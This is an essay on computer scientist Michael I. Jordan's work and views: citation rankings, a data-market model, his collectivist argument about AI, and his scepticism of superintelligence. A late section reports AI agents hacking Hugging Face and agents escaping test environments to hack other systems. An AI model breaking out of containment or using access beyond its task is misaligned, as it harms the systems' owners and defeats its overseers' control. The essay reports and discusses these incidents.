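Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni had described the method in *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (2015). An expert read 465 citations in computational linguistics papers and marked each as important if the new paper used or extended the earlier work, or incidental if it only mentioned the work or made a comparison with it. Only about 68 (14.6%) were important. The researchers then trained a program to recognize important citations from clues such as how often a paper cites the work, in which sections, and whether phrases like "we follow" appear nearby. The number of citations in each section was the most useful clue.

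When the program was set to catch 90% of the important citations, 65% of the citations it selected were important. For the 465 citations, that means finding about 61 of the 68 important ones and wrongly adding about 33 incidental ones. Guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. Over an author's whole career, many of these errors should cancel out, unless the program is biased toward some kinds of work.

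If "important" means that later researchers used or extended a work, people who develop widely applicable methods will rank higher than those who settle a question or expose an error. Jordan's best-known papers present methods that others apply. The ranking is good evidence that many computer scientists were building on papers with his name on them. It doesn't show how much of the credit is his, since a citation of the LDA paper also counts for Blei and Ng, and it leaves out his teaching and his part in founding a free journal.

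Other measures also put other people first. Guide2Research's *Top Scientists by H-Index* (2019) ranked computer scientists by h-index, the largest number *h* such that a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Jain came first with 179, and Jordan was sixth with 156. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who died in 2001, was second, with more than twice as many citations as Jordan. This list came out three years after Semantic Scholar's 2016 ranking and used Google Scholar's data, so the two differ in more than method, but Jordan's first place in 2016 clearly depended on what Semantic Scholar chose to count.

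Lance Fortnow, then chair of the School of Computer Science at Georgia Tech, told *Communications of the ACM* that publication records were only a small part of how his school judged candidates. He looked for people whose ideas led the field, and he thought judging that required reading their work and their letters of recommendation.

Jordan liked the project but thought it would have to prove itself over time before researchers fully trusted its rankings. He was more interested in its map of who had influenced whom, where he recognized every name around his own. EdTech Magazine quoted him as saying, "The network is in some sense responsible for the growth of the field."

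## Why did he move to Paris, and what does he argue about AI?

Jordan is now emeritus at Berkeley and heads a research chair on markets and machine learning at Inria in Paris. Five companies, including the electricity company EDF and the railway operator SNCF, sponsor the chair through the Inria Foundation, according to the acknowledgements in Jordan (2025), *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*.

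The exact date of his move is unclear. École Polytechnique's *Towards a new paradigm in artificial intelligence* still placed him at Berkeley in October 2022. It announced OCEAN, a European-funded project on the theory of machine learning that he leads with colleagues in France and Britain. A research paper from February 2024 also listed him only at Berkeley. By June 2025 he was living in France and working at Inria.

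In his speech accepting the BBVA Foundation's award, Jordan said he had come to Europe partly "to flee the current Silicon Valley zeitgeist." He had always seen information technology as a way to augment human intelligence, and he no longer believed that Silicon Valley shared that aim. He made the same point in a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), where he complained of "a rat race and a money race." This suggests he wasn't just trying to please a European audience. There too, he called it only part of the reason. He also has an Italian passport, speaks French, and was already working with researchers in and around Paris.

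### A market for personal data

His recent research combines machine learning with economics. Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, modeled how companies sell their customers' data. Their main example is Mastercard, which sells information about cardholders' transactions. The model has three kinds of participant:

- The user wants the platforms' services but loses privacy when they sell the data.
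- Each platform gains from providing a good service and from selling data, and pays the cost of serving the user.
- The data buyer, such as an advertiser, wants accurate information at a low price.

A platform can protect the user by adding random noise to the data before selling it. More noise makes the user more willing to join but makes the data less valuable. The platforms first decide whether to enter the market and how much noise to add. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides what to buy. Each participant anticipates how the others will respond, so Fallah and colleagues solved the game backward from the buyer's decision.

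In the model each service is worth 0.5 to the user, so

user's net gain = 0.5 × number of services − α × information sold

where α measures how much the user cares about privacy. Suppose α is 2 and the buyer values each unit of information at 1. With two platforms in the market, each adds just enough noise that the user still joins, and the buyer ends up with 0.5 units of information. The services are worth 1 to the user and the privacy loss is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves nothing. The buyer does better. It pays each platform only for what that platform's data add to the other's, about 0.17, so it gets information worth 0.5 for 0.33.

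With only one platform, the user again gains nothing, and the buyer pays the full 0.25 that the information is worth. A second platform therefore helps the buyer but not the user. Competition also raises the participants' total gain.

Banning the sale of data looks like the obvious remedy. It works if every platform is *low-cost*, meaning that the service pays for itself. A *high-cost* platform needs the income from data and would leave the market. Suppose one platform is low-cost and the other spends 0.6 on a service that earns it only 0.5. The model then gives these results:

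| Rule | Value of services | Privacy loss | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ban on selling data | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same minimum noise for both platforms | 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Ban for the low-cost platform, minimum noise for the high-cost one | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the last two rows, the regulator requires the most noise that still lets the high-cost platform stay open. The last rule is best for the user because the high-cost platform has no competing seller, so it can earn the 0.1 it needs while selling less information.

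This ranking helps explain why Jordan said in his 2025 speech that regulators should act "at the level of equilibria, not at the level of algorithms." In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own behavior. A regulator who looked only at what the software does with data would choose the ban because it eliminates the privacy loss, and could miss that the ban also ends the service.

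However, the model assumes that the user knows how much information each platform will leak, which few real customers do. To apply the best rule, a regulator would have to know each platform's costs, and a platform that could sell data only if its costs were high would have a reason to exaggerate them.

### The collectivist argument

In his 2025 essay, Jordan argues that AI as a whole needs this kind of thinking. He objects that the field still takes its goal from the 1950s, when researchers hoped to build thinking machines that would compete with people. In his view, this goal neglects how much of human intelligence is social. Even language models learn from the writing of a vast number of people, so he thinks it is as valid to compare one to a culture as to a person.

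One of his examples comes from experiments with mice. If a mouse learns that there is twice as much food on the left of a maze as on the right, its best choice is to go left every time, but real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time. This works less well for a mouse on its own but better for a group sharing the food. Suppose 30 mice share 20 portions on the left and 10 on the right. If they all go left, the 10 portions on the right go to waste. If each goes left two-thirds of the time, about 20 go left and 10 go right, and nearly all of them eat. At that split, no mouse would gain by switching sides.

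Markets coordinate people on a larger scale. Someone who lives near a fruit market can count on finding fruit, unlike a forager, and might open a pastry shop. Jordan calls markets intelligent in this sense. He wants engineers to design prices and incentives along with the software that makes predictions.

His practical example is UnitedMasters, a music company that uses machine learning to match musicians with brands that need songs. The brand pays the musician directly. Jordan discloses that he sits on the company's board and advised on the design. He reports that it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, which shows that many want such a market but not how much they earn from it.

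He also wants contracts that take account of what companies know and regulators don't. A company may suspect that its self-driving vehicle is unsafe and submit it anyway, hoping to pass the test by luck. Jordan and his collaborators discourage this with *e-values*, measures of the evidence for safety that average at most 1 if the vehicle is unsafe. Suppose the company pays $10 million to enter the test, and the regulator caps the company's earnings from approval at $10 million times the e-value. A company with an unsafe vehicle can then expect to get back no more than it paid, while a company with a safe one can expect a profit.

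The essay's weak point is its confidence in markets. Jordan writes that social intelligence "can be naturally aligned with human welfare," but in his data-market model the user gains nothing until a regulator intervenes. Markets can coordinate people well and still distribute the benefits badly, as he accepts many online markets do. He told Schrepel that AI summaries have weakened people's incentive to write for Wikipedia. He proposes designing markets that return value to contributors, but whoever controls the platform may have no reason to adopt one.

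The essay also gives no reason to think that individual machines will stay weak. Jordan allows that the members of his networks can be intelligent. His argument is about what engineers should build, and someone who expects superintelligence could accept most of it.

### From the 2019 essays to the 2026 lecture

Jordan's public criticism began with the term "AI." He published *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* online in 2018 and in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019. It opens with an ultrasound scan on which a specialist saw white spots, a possible sign of Down syndrome. The evidence for the link came from a British study about ten years old. Jordan noticed that the machine used for the scan had a higher resolution than the one in the study, so the spots might be noise. The medical system needed to keep track of where its statistics came from and when they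 still applied, and a more humanlike machine would not have solved that problem.

The title of his second 2019 essay, *Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics*, shows that he was turning toward economics. The BBVA Foundation gives traffic as an example of the problems he has since worked on. If a navigation app sends every driver down the fastest road, that road jams, so a good recommendation for one driver depends on what the app tells the others.

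Stephen Hanson, a brain scientist at Rutgers University, answered the first essay with his own, *AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing*. When the two debated in June 2021, in the conversation AIhub published, Hanson described a Google translation system whose developers knew little about grammar. Jordan doubted this approach would be very successful in the real world, and Hanson replied that people were already using it. Events have favored Hanson, because today's language models also learn without built-in rules of grammar, and Jordan calls their output strikingly fluent in his 2025 essay.

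They also disagreed about protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, on which the AI company DeepMind had made great progress. Jordan praised the work as good science but insisted it was "not AI," only optimization and biological knowledge combined by good engineers. But if every success counts as engineering, none can count in favor of AI. Hanson, who was not defending superintelligence either, doubted that a big enough network would suddenly become intelligent and expected another backlash against neural networks.

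By 2026 Jordan was arguing mainly against talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He put the case mildly in his lecture at the London School of Economics (LSE) on 21 October. According to LSE's announcement, *A collectivist, economic perspective on AI* (2026), he argued for studying AI on two levels at once, as a single machine and as the network of people, markets and institutions around it. He had spoken more sharply to Cerf in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview that the French newspaper *Libération* published on 4 October.

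### Is superintelligence science fiction?

Jordan told Cerf that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term," though not an absurd idea. He considered it harmless as an occasional topic but very harmful as the dominant one. He had already called AGI "a PR term" on Machine Learning Street Talk, where his main worry was the effect on people in their twenties who want to build useful things. They hear either that the technology may wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. These forecasts may well discourage them but could still be correct.

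Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop back-propagation, now warns that AI could threaten humanity. As Jordan tells it, Hinton believes researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make many copies and combine what the copies learn, and the resulting exponential growth would lead to superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

Some of these steps are sounder than Jordan allows. Developers already train large models by running many copies on different data and combining the weight changes, which brains can't do. Hinton has emphasized this advantage in talks since 2023. His argument also doesn't require anyone to understand the brain, because he has suggested that back-propagation may be a better learning method than the brain's own. The last step is the most open to doubt, because copies that share what they learn will learn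 faster but won't necessarily far exceed people at nearly everything.

Recent results make it harder to dismiss superintelligence as fiction. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* disproved a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. One of the company's models had found the core algorithm with no human input. This doesn't establish superintelligence, because it is a result in a single field where a computer can check the answer, but it does show a machine making a discovery that experts had missed.

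Jordan distinguishes Yoshua Bengio, his former postdoctoral researcher, from Hinton. He told Cerf that Bengio was "a little different" because he takes action and works directly on safety. Bengio's warnings and views of the danger are close to Hinton's, though, and both men signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop safer kinds of AI. If Jordan respects that work, it is hard to see why the concern behind it should count as science fiction.

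### The agent incident and the calls for regulation

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Cerf asked Jordan whether this was fear marketing or a sign of something new in the models. Jordan said it was both, but above all bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. By his account, OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged the behavior.

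Chemical engineers deliberately set off explosions in sealed vessels to learn which mixtures are dangerous, but they must keep the explosions contained. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases support Jordan's charge of bad engineering, though the fault lies more in the containment than in the decision to run such tests.

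He also mocked the idea that the agents were self-aware and wanted to destroy people. The more serious concern is that an agent may break into a computer because doing so helps with its task, which doesn't require self-awareness. A more capable agent could do more damage after the same engineering mistake. Bad engineering and dangerous technology can therefore both be to blame, as in an accident at a chemical plant.

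Jordan dismissed AI companies' calls for a slowdown and for regulation as "theater." He argued that the companies know they will keep going and want to control the rules. He added that once their shares trade publicly, "saving humanity" will give them an excuse for missing financial targets.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later made more specific commitments in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The proposal is a better reply to Jordan than the delay, because a company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to offer the government that power. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

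The companies' motives also don't show whether the rules would be good. Jordan himself said in his 2025 speech that AI systems will need regulation.

### Do language models lack error bars?

An error bar shows how far off an estimate might be, as when a pollster reports 52% plus or minus 3. On the podcast Schrepel released on 30 November 2026, Jordan argued that language models have no error bars. They sound equally certain whatever anyone tells them, and nobody tracks how old or how representative their data are.

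In the 2025 essay, Jordan argues that a model can write "probably" or "I'm not sure" because people wrote such things in its training data, so the words need not reflect any calculation of uncertainty. A doctor who relies on medical data several years old, he adds, should be less confident than one with fresh data, and he thinks current models handle such judgments far worse than people do.

The claim is too strong if it means that models contain no usable information about their own uncertainty. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 tested the model's next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Before the final stages of training, answers the model gave a probability of about 80% were right about 80% of the time. The match worsened after the training that turned the model into a chatbot, which fits Jordan's complaint about how the finished products sound.

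Forecasting contests are a harder test because they reward accurate probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Systems built for forecasting can evidently handle some kinds of uncertainty very well, but that doesn't help someone who asks an ordinary chatbot a medical question and can't tell how old the underlying evidence is.

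Jordan and his collaborators have a partial remedy, *prediction-powered inference*, which corrects a model's predictions using a smaller set of verified answers. Suppose a model analyzes 10,000 X-rays and finds a disease in 12% of them. Doctors check a random 200 and find that the model's figure for those is 3 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 9%, and the variation in the model's errors on those 200 largely determines the error bar. If the model is usually right, the error bar is narrower than one based on the doctors' 200 cases alone. The method gives reliable error bars for averages and other summaries of many cases, but it doesn't measure how trustworthy a single chatbot answer is.
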